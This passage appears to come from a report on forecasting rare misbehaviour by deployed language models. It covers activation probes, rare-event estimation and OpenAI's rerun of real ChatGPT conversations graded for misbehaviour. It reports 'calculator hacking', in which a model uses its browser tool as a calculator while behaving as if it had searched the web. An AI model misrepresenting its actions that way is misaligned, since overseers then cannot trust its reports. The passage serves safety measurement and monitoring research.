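In principle, a provider could apply the same method to probe scores, which take up little enough storage to keep for every conversation. But forecasts based on activations have a known problem. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. One approach rescales activations so that their coordinates are uncorrelated, then treats the coordinates as independent. Outliers in the residual stream can survive this rescaling, which mainly makes the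 estimates for rare events too high.

The same paper also breaks a rare event into steps, each of which is fairly common given the one before. If one input in ten passes each step, one in a million passes all six. Researchers can generate the many inputs needed at every step in a laboratory, but can't obtain them from a fixed archive of real conversations. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly adapts methods from statistical physics, where direct sampling is also too slow.

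OpenAI ran the most extensive published test on real traffic. Williams and colleagues took about 1.3 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. A grader checked these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers later compared the predicted rates with the rates after release. Most predictions were within a factor of two to five.

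The largest prediction error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later measured 35.2. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated setting and the real service, which a bigger sample would not have corrected. Sample size does matter for rarer failures. They note that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million, and suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for the oversampling.

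OpenAI says the technique could measure any property of a deployed model. A provider could therefore record activations from any layer during the reruns without slowing the live service, but the replies would be new ones that no user received. The original study excluded temporary chats, business customers, API traffic and conversations with attachments, so it has the same gaps as any other sample of eligible traffic.

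Public conversations fill only some of those gaps. Sheahan and Carroll repeated the exercise with about 100,000 WildChat conversations, and 95% of the predicted rates were within a factor of about 11 of the real ones. The errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agent work than for the rest. WildChat contains a million conversations, so even if its users behaved like the reference deployment's, researchers could expect one case of the mechanism in it.
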